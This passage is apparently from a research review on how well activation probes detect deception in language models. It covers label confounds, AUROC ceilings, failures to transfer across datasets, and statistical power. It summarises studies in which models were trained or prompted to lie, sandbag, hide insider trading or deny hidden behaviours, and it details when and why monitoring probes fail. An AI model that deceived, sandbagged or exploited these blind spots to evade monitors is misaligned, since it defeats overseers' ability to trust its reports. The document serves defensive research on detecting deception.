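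Rival trials are such examples, because the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth. On these trials, a fixed probe's AUROC for one label is 1 minus its AUROC for the other. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. The probe fitted on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The first probe's low AUROC for the truth therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

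The second probe was trained on about 700 examples and the first on about 350, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the second probe may be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, although the model deceived rivals on only some of the trials in this version.

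When the intended property is aliased with another, a probe may track either one. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes fitted on their ally trials still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In another experiment, Jayabahu varied the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals and compared two probes on one variant. One was fitted on ally trials from that variant and the other on ally trials from a reference prompt. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

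Jayabahu's main recommendation is to fit truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts, with each statement labelled by whether it is true. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found a similar remedy for negation in 2024. A truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a signal that depends on whether the statement is negated, and adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. Jayabahu's remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

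The other recommendations concern comparisons between conditions:

- Score one frozen probe in every condition and report it beside probes refitted for each. Over 14 prompt variants, the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 and the frozen one from 0.875 to 1.000. (Freezing has its own risks. One frozen probe fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while a refitted one reached 1.000.)
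- Vary the output symbols so that they don't reveal the answer's meaning.
- Report how often the model deceives separately for each true answer. A model that always tells rivals "1" answers falsely about half the time without deceiving selectively.
- Choose token positions that correspond across models' chat formats, and report the uncertainty of every score.

### The highest score a lie detector could reach

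In most datasets, the instruction and the lie agree on many examples but not all. Let *d*_honest be the share of responses that are lies when the instruction calls for honesty, and *d*_deceptive the share when it calls for deception. With equal numbers of each, Jayabahu gives the rate at which the instruction label matches actual lying as

½[(1 − *d*_honest) + *d*_deceptive].

A model that lies in 2% of responses under the honest instruction and 70% under the deceptive one has an agreement rate of ½(0.98 + 0.70) = 0.84, where 1 is perfect aliasing.

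The formula also gives the AUROC of a perfect lie detector scored against the instruction labels. Suppose the model never lies under the honest instruction, and a share *q* of the responses labelled "deceptive" are not lies and score like honest ones. Draw one "deceptive" and one honest response at random. With probability 1 − *q* the first is a lie, and the detector ranks it higher. With probability *q* neither is a lie, and the detector ranks the pair correctly half the time. The AUROC is

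(1 − *q*) + *q*/2 = 1 − *q*/2.

Wrong labels limit the AUROC that a real lie detector can be expected to reach, so a probe that scores above this ceiling is detecting something other than lying. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reported AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters. System prompts told the models to answer factual questions either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods. According to a summary of the study on the website Paper Notes, 29–41% of the "deceptive" labels may be wrong, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. The ceiling would then be between 0.80 and 0.86.

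At *q* = 0.29, real lies can contribute at most 0.71 to the AUROC, even if every one of them outranks every honest response. The other 0.288 of the observed 0.998 must come from correct answers given under the instruction to lie, so the AUROC for those answers against honest responses must be at least 0.288/0.29, or 0.993. At *q* = 0.41, it must be at least 0.995. The probe therefore separates correct answers almost perfectly by the instruction that preceded them. The exact value of *q* hardly matters, because a perfect lie detector could reach 0.998 only if *q* were 0.004 or less.

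This rules out a probe that detects only lies, but doesn't identify what this one detects. It could be the instruction itself, or an intention to deceive that the model formed but failed to carry out. The second possibility seems less likely for easy factual questions, because a model with that intention should easily produce a wrong answer.

A more direct test is whether the probe separates lies from truthful answers when every response was given under the instruction to lie. Jayabahu tried this with instruction-pair probes, holding out one wording of the instructions at a time. Only two of the five wordings produced at least 25 responses of each kind, and the AUROCs for those two were 0.607 and 0.080. In a separate control, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value for the bit, so none could be a lie, and the probes still separated the two instructions.

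### Eight earlier probes under role-play

When a model role-plays, the label could record the persona's belief or the default assistant's. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the default assistant's because a user who reads a false answer sees the same content whatever the model's internal reason for writing it. They asked each question five times without a persona and kept it only if the assistant's answers were correct. Readers who reject that choice can still use the results by taking the label to mean "false according to the default assistant".

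The dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models, which play 15 personas such as an astrologer and a phrenologist. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them also in a chat-adapted version. Most had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B when each answer kept its own prompt. That prompt reveals the label, so the table below uses the shared persona prompt described earlier.

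They also built three datasets in which the false answer has a feature that true answers normally have. In the first, the false answer is more probable than the true one because the prompt includes worked examples under a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. In the second, the false answer matches a persona's private belief, but the prompt doesn't specify whether the persona will express it. The third is the bracket test described earlier, in which the false answer follows a formatting instruction. The table gives AUROCs for Llama and omits the two Apollo probes because their main results appear above.

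| Probe | What its training label records | Shared persona prompt | False answer more probable | False answer fits persona's belief | False answer follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe adapted to chat | Whether a statement is true | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Representation engineering | Whether the instruction called for honesty | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| DolusChat | Whether the response contradicts facts in the prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
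| Did-You-Lie | Whether the model lied, after an instruction to do so | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe | Whether a statement is true, including after instructions to answer falsely | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the label records only whether a statement is true, yet the probe ranks obedient wrong answers above disobedient correct ones about nine times in ten. In its training data, the user asks the model to state a fact, so true statements follow the instruction and false ones break it. Even accurate labels can't separate truth from obedience in this data.

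Von Klinski and colleagues removed the confound by adding questions with system prompts that require the wrong answer. Their new probe was trained on similar conflicts, so its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising. Its AUROC of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. Some confounds probably remain unidentified. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe had near-perfect scores on all three special datasets but an AUROC of only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

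### Finding examples with certain labels

Researchers have doubted what such probes measure since the first attempts. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann argued in *Still no lie detector for language models* that existing probes may fail to generalize and that lie detection also faces conceptual obstacles. Some methods avoid unreliable labels by using none. Contrast-consistent search, a leading example, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as probabilities of truth should.

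Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can meet this condition. For instance, if a character in the text has an opinion on each statement, "the character agrees" also switches between a statement and its negation. In their experiments, the unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent. The researchers expected later methods to still have difficulty separating a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. The persona results show the same difficulty in probes trained with labels.

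Smith and colleagues argue that measuring how well a deception detector works requires examples that researchers can confidently call deceptive or honest, and that researchers don't yet have enough of them. For example, a model trained to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password may be concealing its ability, or it may have learned to answer this way without any notion of concealment. Its answers would be the same either way, so if a probe doesn't flag them, researchers can't tell whether it missed deception or there was none to detect. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and judge them valuable but insufficient alone.

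### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build the missing examples at the UK AI Security Institute. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false in the context where it makes the statement. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of these models held beliefs that contradicted their supposed lies.

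Cooney and colleagues trained their own models from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. A system prompt described a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations, making deliberate mistakes in English-language maths questions or assuming that the user is a woman, and instructed the model to deny it when asked. They collected responses under this prompt, had another model edit them lightly, and trained the Qwen models to produce them without the prompt. Seven behaviours and two Qwen models gave 14 combinations, but one did not lie consistently enough, which left 13 trained models.

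To verify the beliefs, they read the models' written reasoning and discarded every response where it showed no clear sign of the belief. They had trained the models on such reasoning, so it might not reflect what determines the answers. To address this, they also tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief matters only indirectly. In French, for example, "I went" is written differently for a woman and a man. Among the models trained to assume a user's gender, Qwen 3.5 did so in 60% of such cases and Qwen 3.6 in 78%, compared with 49% for one of the better earlier models. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

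Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors on these models and on prompted lies. For the prompted lies, they used questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The table shows medians for three of the detectors, with thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. Chance is 0.50 for both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
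|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning as well as the answer, did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison is unfair to the other three detectors because Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, which selected for lies that a reader of the reasoning can catch. The problem is hard to avoid. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so any verified test set leaves out the lies that no available method can verify.

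The drop in balanced accuracy makes the probes look worse than they are. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, and much of its drop came from a threshold that did not suit the new responses. Cooney and colleagues found a threshold error in the code released with the original Apollo study. The code pooled the scores of individual tokens instead of averaging them within each response. Correcting this error lowered the detection rate on a role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

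The probes failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen 3.5 the gender instructions as a prompt, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was already at chance, and its AUROC was 0.68. The probe evidently does not cover this kind of lie, whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so the training probably caused its later drop.

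Wrong answer keys also cause label errors. One part of Liars' Bench uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and treats an answer as a possible lie if the model gets the question right in harmless contexts and wrong in a harmful one. A model that Cooney and colleagues used to check the answer key disagreed with it on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If none of that 34% were lies, and the honest labels were correct, a perfect lie detector would reach an AUROC of only 0.83. The maximum may be higher, because a model that believes the key's wrong answer and gives a different one in the harmful context is still contradicting its own belief.

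### The case for detecting instructions or intentions

A probe that doesn't detect lies can still be useful. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" that lie detectors will help auditors find misbehaviour alongside other tools from a "strong hope" that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A signal that merely accompanies lying is enough for the weak hope, because the aim is to prevent harm whatever the model believes. A detector of intentions would even catch misleading truths and failed lies, which a lie detector would miss.

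Detecting an instruction is less useful in itself, because a developer can usually read the system prompt. The value of instruction-trained probes depends on whether a model's activations are similar when it deceives unprompted and when it is told to deceive. The Apollo probe's success on concealed insider trading suggests that they sometimes are, but its failure on the gender secrets shows that this isn't always the case.

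Deceptive intentions and false statements may also often occur together in practice. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu et al., 2026) scored 16 models separately on their bias towards a hidden objective and on contradictions between their beliefs and answers. For most models, the two scores rose together as tasks became harder. This correlation could help a monitor, but it also makes it harder to tell which of the two a probe detects.

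The strong hope requires labels that record belief. A safety argument might rest on the claim that, with at least 95% probability, a model does not believe it has some harmful goal. A probe that detects instructions offers little support for that claim. Cooney and colleagues consider current detectors far from this standard. After heavy optimization, their best detector on GLM 5.1, a large open-weight model, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 without reading the model's reasoning, though this was on lies the model had been prompted to tell.

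## Transfer to new datasets and styles

A held-out split takes its test examples from the same source as the training examples. Both sets share templates, prompts and a labelling rule, so a shortcut that works in training also works in testing. For example, a probe that used full stops to tell AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts would have scored almost perfectly on held-out prompts from the two datasets. A transfer test applies the probe, without refitting it, to a dataset built differently, where the shortcut may be missing or may even predict the opposite label.

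How much a transfer test reveals depends on how different the new dataset is from the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* evaluates five probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B with instruction pairs like Apollo's. Three of the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts. The best AUROC was 0.992 on AI Liar, a set of 54 examples from 27 scenarios, but only 0.706 on a set of role-play scenarios. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same response after different system prompts, whereas in the role-play data they contain different responses to the same prompt. AI Liar therefore tested the probes on new content in the same design as the training data, which is only a little harder than a held-out split.

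A probe can transfer because two datasets share a confound, such as length. *Rift* (2026) reports deception probes that transfer from one model family to another. When the researchers padded the honest prompts to match the length of the deceptive ones, transfer between Qwen 2.5 and SmolLM2 remained strong, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the transfers involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed.

### What to freeze

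In a fair transfer test, the researcher fixes the probe's weights, layer, tokens, sign and threshold before using the new dataset's labels, and then uses those labels only to compute the final score. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), a paper on classifiers that have to work on new kinds of data, calls any selection based on the test data an "oracle" method. It recommends that researchers identify oracle results as such and limit their own access to the test data.

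Researchers can easily leave small choices open. *Probing and Steering* chose its layer on the training data alone, but the 0.992 and the 0.706 came from different probes rather than a single frozen one. The choice of sign matters more, because a researcher who can reverse the probe's sign after seeing the result will never have to report an AUROC below 0.5.

A fixed threshold can fail on new data even if the AUROC stays the same. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for honest responses and 3 for deceptive ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives a detector FPR of 1% and catches 75% of the deceptive responses. If every score in a new dataset is higher by 1, the FPR rises to 9%. If every score is lower by 1, the probe catches only 37% of the deceptive responses. The AUROC is 0.98 in all three cases.

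Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold on unrelated chat data and kept it for the new settings, which is the right test for a monitor that nobody will recalibrate. Resetting the threshold to a 1% false positive rate requires only honest examples from the new setting, which a developer can often collect, but choosing the layer or the sign also requires deceptive examples.

### Kumar's test of eight styles and four explanations

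Kumar's study of four Gemma 3 models, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tries to explain why probes fail on new data. According to the Paper Notes summary, Kumar used role-play scenarios and questions from MASK on which the model's answer contradicts its apparent belief, as well as the factual questions described earlier. Kumar stated four hypotheses in advance:

- Deception lies along a single direction in the activations.
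- It occupies a subspace with several dimensions.
- The directions for different kinds of deception form a cone, meaning that each is a positive mixture of a few basic directions.
- The probe really measures entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token.

The probes' AUROCs were near-perfect on clean data but collapsed when Kumar changed the writing style in eight ways, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. The probes did worse on larger models. To test whether larger models represent deception in a more fragile way, Kumar added some of the styles to the probes' training data for the models with 4 and 27 billion parameters and tested the new probes on the remaining styles. The mean AUROC recovered to between 0.979 and 0.983. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused both the collapse and the worse results on larger models.

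This is good evidence that varied training data makes a probe robust to style. It is weaker evidence that the probe detects deception, because the labels still record the instruction given to the model, and some of the "deceptive" answers were probably correct. An unseen style is also only a small change if the questions and the method of eliciting lies stay the same.

Probes trained on a dataset with one kind of deception transferred poorly to datasets with other kinds. This may be because each kind is easiest to detect at a different layer. To test this, Kumar compared three procedures: testing the original probe at its own best layer, applying its weights to activations from the new dataset's best layer, and retraining the probe on the original data at that layer. The last two had an unfair advantage because finding the new dataset's best layer requires labels from that dataset, yet transfer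 stayed poor. Kumar therefore attributes the failure to probes for different datasets pointing in different directions. The directions could differ because the model represents the kinds of deception differently, or because each probe learned the confounds of its own dataset.

The entropy hypothesis clearly failed, since the correlation between probe scores and entropy was at most 0.454, and removing the part of the scores that entropy predicts lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. The cone hypothesis is harder to test because one of the effects it predicts, better transfer in one direction than the other, could also come from confounds.

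Kumar tested the first two hypotheses using principal components, the directions along which activations vary, ordered from most variation to least. A probe on the first component alone had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes on five or more components recovered the signal. But when Kumar compared the components with a permutation null, he found no significant dimensions in any dataset.

These results are compatible, because several components can together predict the labels well even when none is significant alone. Suppose five components each have an AUROC of 0.70 and their noise is independent. The classes are then 0.74 standard deviations apart along each component and √5 × 0.74 = 1.66 apart along the best combination, which has an AUROC of 0.88. With 25 examples per class and a Bonferroni correction for 50 components, a single component would need an AUROC of about 0.75 to be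 significant. All five would typically fall below that threshold, while the combination would easily exceed it. Kumar accordingly describes the signal as "distributed sub-threshold features".

Kumar's rejection of a single direction is less convincing. A linear probe on five components computes a weighted sum of weighted sums, so it still scores activations along one direction. The result for the first component shows only that the direction of greatest variation is a poor deception probe. The failed transfer is better evidence, but it isn't decisive either. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had AUROCs of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them, so a shared direction existed even though the separate probes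 had missed it. (The joint probe had seen examples from every domain, so its scores say nothing about a new one.)

### Scores far below 0.5

Some probes do much worse than chance on a new dataset. In one set of tests, probes trained on Apollo's role-play responses generally gave deceptive sandbagging responses lower scores than honest ones on all five models tested. The AUROCs were 0.157 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.186 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.205 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.221 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.273 for Gemma 2 9B. With 512 honest and 420 deceptive responses, the standard errors were at most 0.016, so sampling error doesn't explain the reversal. The five results are not independent, because every model processed the same responses, which Llama 3.3 70B had written.

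The sandbagging scores are part of a set of 30 transfers among role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. The mean AUROC was 0.468, which is close to chance, but five results were strongly reversed and the other 25 averaged 0.52. A table of transfer scores should show each one, because a probe that scores 0.1 on one dataset and 0.9 on another has the same mean as a probe that scores 0.5 on both, even though the two behave very differently.

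A linear probe usually reverses when the feature it learned is associated with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other. If lies are longer than honest answers in the role-play data and shorter in the sandbagging data, a probe that learned length will reverse. Topic could also cause a reversal. The sandbagging questions come from different collections, and a question's collection alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946. It is unclear whether the probes used this information.

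Training labels can also cause a reversal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, one probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. For its training data, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest and labeled true statements as lies because those statements broke the user's expectation. A probe that learned anything about truth from those labels would tend to reverse on ordinary statements.

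The same study found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.98. For probes with weights *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ, it is

*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ᵦ / √(*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ₐ · *w*ᵦᵀΣ*w*ᵦ),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B classifies its own dataset well, a probe whose scores correlate with B's will also do well there, and one with a strong negative correlation will reverse. The measure requires a probe trained on the new dataset's labels, so it can explain a transfer result but can't forecast one.

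Reversing the scores of the five role-play probes would give AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84 on sandbagging. The scores therefore carry information, but using it requires labels from the new dataset to determine the correct sign. Ten deceptive and ten honest examples would be enough to do this more than 99% of the time if the reversed AUROC is 0.8. However, a monitor is supposed to catch deception that nobody has examples of yet.

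Even an AUROC far from 0.5 may mean little, because random directions can also score far from 0.5. Yen applied the probe for contradictions between a text and the model's memory to small sets of claims in which the model had either corrected an altered year or copied it. The AUROC reached 0.98 at the last layer and fell to 0.22 and 0.18 at two early ones. At the last layer, the middle 95% of random directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91. The ranges at other layers were also wide, and both low scores fell within the ranges for their layers. After Holm's correction for 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. Yen suspects that a few directions with high variance happen to separate these small sets, but did not test this. If random directions range as widely on the sandbagging data, an AUROC of 0.157 is not evidence of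 an "anti-deception" feature.

### Averaging over different tokens

A follow-up experiment on Llama 3.2 3B tested whether response format could explain the reversal. Role-play responses are free dialogue, whereas sandbagging responses follow a multiple-choice format. The experiment replaced each of 912 sandbagging responses with a fixed sentence stating only the chosen answer. It also compared two separately trained probes, one averaging activations over the whole response and the other over the last four tokens.

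| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The fixed sentence raised the AUROC by 0.207 under one rule and lowered it by 0.192 under the other. The 95% interval for the difference between these changes was 0.350 to 0.448. The four-token window was chosen before this test, in exploratory work on another model, so it was not chosen to produce the result.

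Using the last four tokens removed the reversal on the original responses, but a score of 0.577 is still close to useless. The fixed sentence also removes the reasoning that determined whether a response counted as sandbagging, so the experiment can't show that format alone caused the reversal. It does show that the reversal of role-play probes on sandbagging depends on which tokens are averaged. Reports of transfer tests therefore need to state which tokens the probe used in training and in testing.

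### Restoring transfer with a few principal components

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether a role-play probe transfers better when it uses only part of the activations. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on sandbagging and on two insider-trading datasets, "report" and "confirm". In "report", the model decides whether to disclose that it used a tip. In "confirm", it has already hidden the tip and a manager asks again.

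The activations were reduced to the first 100 principal components of the role-play data. A greedy search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset. It stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirm | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play probe, all activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
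| Role-play probe, components from the greedy search | 0.929 | Not much higher | 0.832 |
| Role-play probe, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | Not much higher | 0.662 |
| Probe trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The probe's weights came only from role-play examples, but the greedy search compared more than a thousand candidate probes by how well they separated labelled examples from the target dataset. Yoo and Skapars scored the result on a held-out fifth of that dataset, so chance fits to the examples used in the search don't inflate the score. The score doesn't estimate performance on a dataset without labels, and they call it an upper bound. The search shows that directions learned from role-play data can work on sandbagging if someone knows which ones to keep.

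The third row of the table is closer to a real transfer test. For each component, a language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest, described the contrast, and rated how likely the component was to be useful elsewhere. Keeping the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the oracle on "report" but only 25% on sandbagging, without target labels. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. More information can give a probe more shortcuts to learn. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* similarly found that access to more of a model's layers did not always help lie detectors on kinds of lies absent from their training data.

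The baseline AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging is much higher than the 0.157 reported above, although both come from probes trained on role-play responses and applied to Llama 3.1 8B. The studies used different layers, activation scaling and selections of responses. Those choices moved the AUROC by 0.45, from strongly reversed to slightly better than chance.

### Treating datasets as the sample

On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.94 on held-out role-play responses but 0.157 on sandbagging. Testing it on more role-play responses would have made the 0.94 more precise but no closer to 0.157, because an interval calculated within one dataset applies only to new responses from that dataset. For a claim about new datasets, the sample size is the number of datasets tested, just as it is the number of scenarios for a claim about new scenarios.

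Medical researchers face this problem when they test a diagnostic model in several hospitals. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* describes a standard model with two levels:

*Y*ₖ ~ Normal(μₖ, σₖ²) and μₖ ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

Here *Y*ₖ is the observed score on dataset *k*, μₖ is the true score on that dataset, and σₖ is the error from the limited number of examples. The true scores vary around an overall mean μ with standard deviation τ. Collecting more responses reduces σₖ but does not change τ.

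Suppose a frozen probe has AUROCs of 0.96, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55 on five new datasets, each with 500 deceptive and 500 honest responses. AUROCs tend to have a skewed distribution across studies, and *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* found that the logit, ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)), usually brings them closest to a normal distribution. The calculation then goes as follows:

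1. The logits are 3.18, 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.20. Their mean is 1.56, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83, and their standard deviation is 1.16. Almost all of this spread is real, because σₖ is small with 1,000 responses.
2. With five datasets, the *t* distribution has four degrees of freedom and a 95% multiplier of 2.78. The interval for the mean is 1.56 ± 2.78 × 1.16/√5, or 0.12 to 3.01.
3. The interval for the next dataset has to include the spread between datasets as well as the uncertainty about the mean. It is 1.56 ± 2.78 × 1.16 × √(1 + 1/5), or −1.97 to 5.10.
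4. Converting back gives AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.95 for the mean and 0.12 to 0.99 for the next dataset.

| What the interval describes | 95% interval for AUROC |
|---|---|
| New responses from the dataset that scored 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| The average over these five datasets | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| The average over all such datasets | 0.53 to 0.95 |
| The next dataset | 0.12 to 0.99 |

A researcher who treats 5,000 responses as the sample gets the interval in the second row, which is the most misleading of the four if readers take it as a forecast. *Hospital length of stay prediction for general surgery and total knee arthroplasty* notes that an interval for a new observation is always wider than one for the mean. With 20 datasets and the same spread, the interval for the next dataset would still run from 0.28 to 0.98. Only a probe that performs more consistently across datasets would narrow it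 much further.

Real studies often have fewer than five datasets. The same calculation on Yoo and Skapars's three baseline scores gives an interval of 0.06 to 0.99 for the score on the next dataset. Two of the three scores also share the insider-trading scenario, so the three are not really independent draws.

The calculation also assumes that the next dataset resembles a random draw from the same population as the tested ones. Researchers usually test on whatever datasets are available, many of them written by the same few groups, and deception by a deployed model may not resemble any of them. A narrower claim is easier to support. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) concludes that organizations should build specialized probes for the threats they expect rather than seek a universal detector. A researcher concerned only with concealed trading could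 test on ten independently written trading scenarios, and the scores would probably vary less than scores across all kinds of lies.

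## What a failed probe shows: statistical power

A probe's AUROC close to 0.5 more strongly suggests that the model does not represent deception if the probe was likely to succeed when there was a signal. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model's activations are equally likely to carry no deception signal or one that would give a probe an AUROC of 0.60. A test on 25 deceptive and 25 honest responses would detect that signal about a third of the time, so a non-significant result lowers the probability of a signal only from 50% to 41%. With 103 responses in each class, the power is 80% and a non-significant result lowers the probability to 17%.

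The absence of a signal is only one of several explanations for a score near chance:

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The activations carry no signal | Rule out the explanations below, then test for absence directly |
| The test set is too small | Calculate the power |
| Only a few examples carry the signal | Check how many "deceptive" responses are really deceptive |
| The code is nonlinear | Try a nonlinear probe, with more data |
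| The probe reads the wrong layer or token | Test a property that the model certainly represents at the same place |

A large sample addresses only one possible reason for a probe's failure, low statistical power. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a preregistered test of whether activations reveal the state behind an option that a model did not choose. The test used 293 pairs from 200 families of items, which met its criteria for a sufficient sample, and the probe performed near chance. The researchers concluded that the probe had failed, but they did not determine why. The information might not have been accessible in the activations, or the probe might have been unable to read it.

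In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a probe for two-option questions fell to chance accuracy when the researchers fitted it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. A different readout, which contrasts the answer options, still recovered the concealed information. If the researchers had tried only the first readout, they might have concluded that the information was gone.

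### Positive controls

A positive control applies the same method to something that should produce a signal. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used one to check a measure of whether a direction lies within a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. At the last token before OLMo 3 7B's reply, directions built from moral content scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. Since the measure could not pick out directions known to be moral, a low score for any other direction could not show whether it was moral.

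The likely cause is that activations at this token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions. A random direction in 15 dimensions typically overlaps any three-dimensional subspace by about √(3/15), or 0.45. The control worked at the tokens of the request itself, where activations vary along many more dimensions.

Passing a positive control does not guarantee enough power, because the control signal may be much stronger than the one the researcher is looking for. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) reports a null result on physiological data, with positive controls that passed. The researchers then calculated the power and found that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

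Planting signals of known strength gives a better idea of what a test can detect. Braun did this for the contamination test, using simulated activations. The test detected an effect of 1.5, on the simulation's scale, in 78–86% of runs and an effect of 3 in every run, but it was underpowered for effects below about 1. In one comparison, choosing a poor surface feature for the correction cut power from 82.5% to 45%, but the type I error rate stayed at or below 5%, so checking that rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

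### Hai and Li's theory of bias probes

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out how power depends on the share of examples that carry a signal. They studied probes for demographic attributes, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. Many sentences in ordinary text don't mention gender, and a probe can't classify those better than chance.

In this statistical model, a share *a* of the examples in each class is informative. Their activations are normally distributed around their class's mean, with the same covariance in both classes. The two means are *s* standard deviations apart along the direction that best separates them. The remaining examples are neutral. Their activations have the same covariance, but are centred on the midpoint between the two means and are unrelated to the label.

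The highest AUROC that any probe can reach is then

AUROC = *a*²Φ(*s*/√2) + 2*a*(1 − *a*)Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − *a*)²/2,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The three terms correspond to pairs in which both examples are informative, one is, or neither is. With *s* = 2, the AUROC is 0.92 if every example is informative but only 0.65 if 30% are.

To find the smallest detectable share, Hai and Li compared the gain over 0.5 with the spread expected by chance. For a weak signal the gain is about *as*/(2√π). With *n* test examples split equally between the classes, the null standard deviation is about 1/√(3*n*). The gain has to equal *z*₁ + *z*₂ of these standard deviations, where *z*₁ is set by the type I error rate and *z*₂ by the power. Solving for *a* gives the threshold

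*a*\* = 2.05(*z*₁ + *z*₂)/(*s*√*n*).

For a one-sided 5% test, *z*₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.842. With *s* = 2 and *n* = 200, the threshold is 2.05 × 2.487/(2 × 14.14), or about 0.18. The full law, without the weak-signal approximation, gives about 0.20, so roughly 40 of the 200 examples must be informative. If only 10% are, the test will usually miss the signal, even though a probe could separate the informative examples with an AUROC of 0.92.

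A nonlinear probe does not help with this problem, because under the model's assumptions the law limits every classifier. In practice, nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones. Of 72 combinations of model, attribute and share, the linear probe detected a signal in 69, a small neural network in 53 and a kernel classifier in 46. A nonlinear probe's failure on a few hundred examples is therefore weak evidence against a nonlinear encoding.

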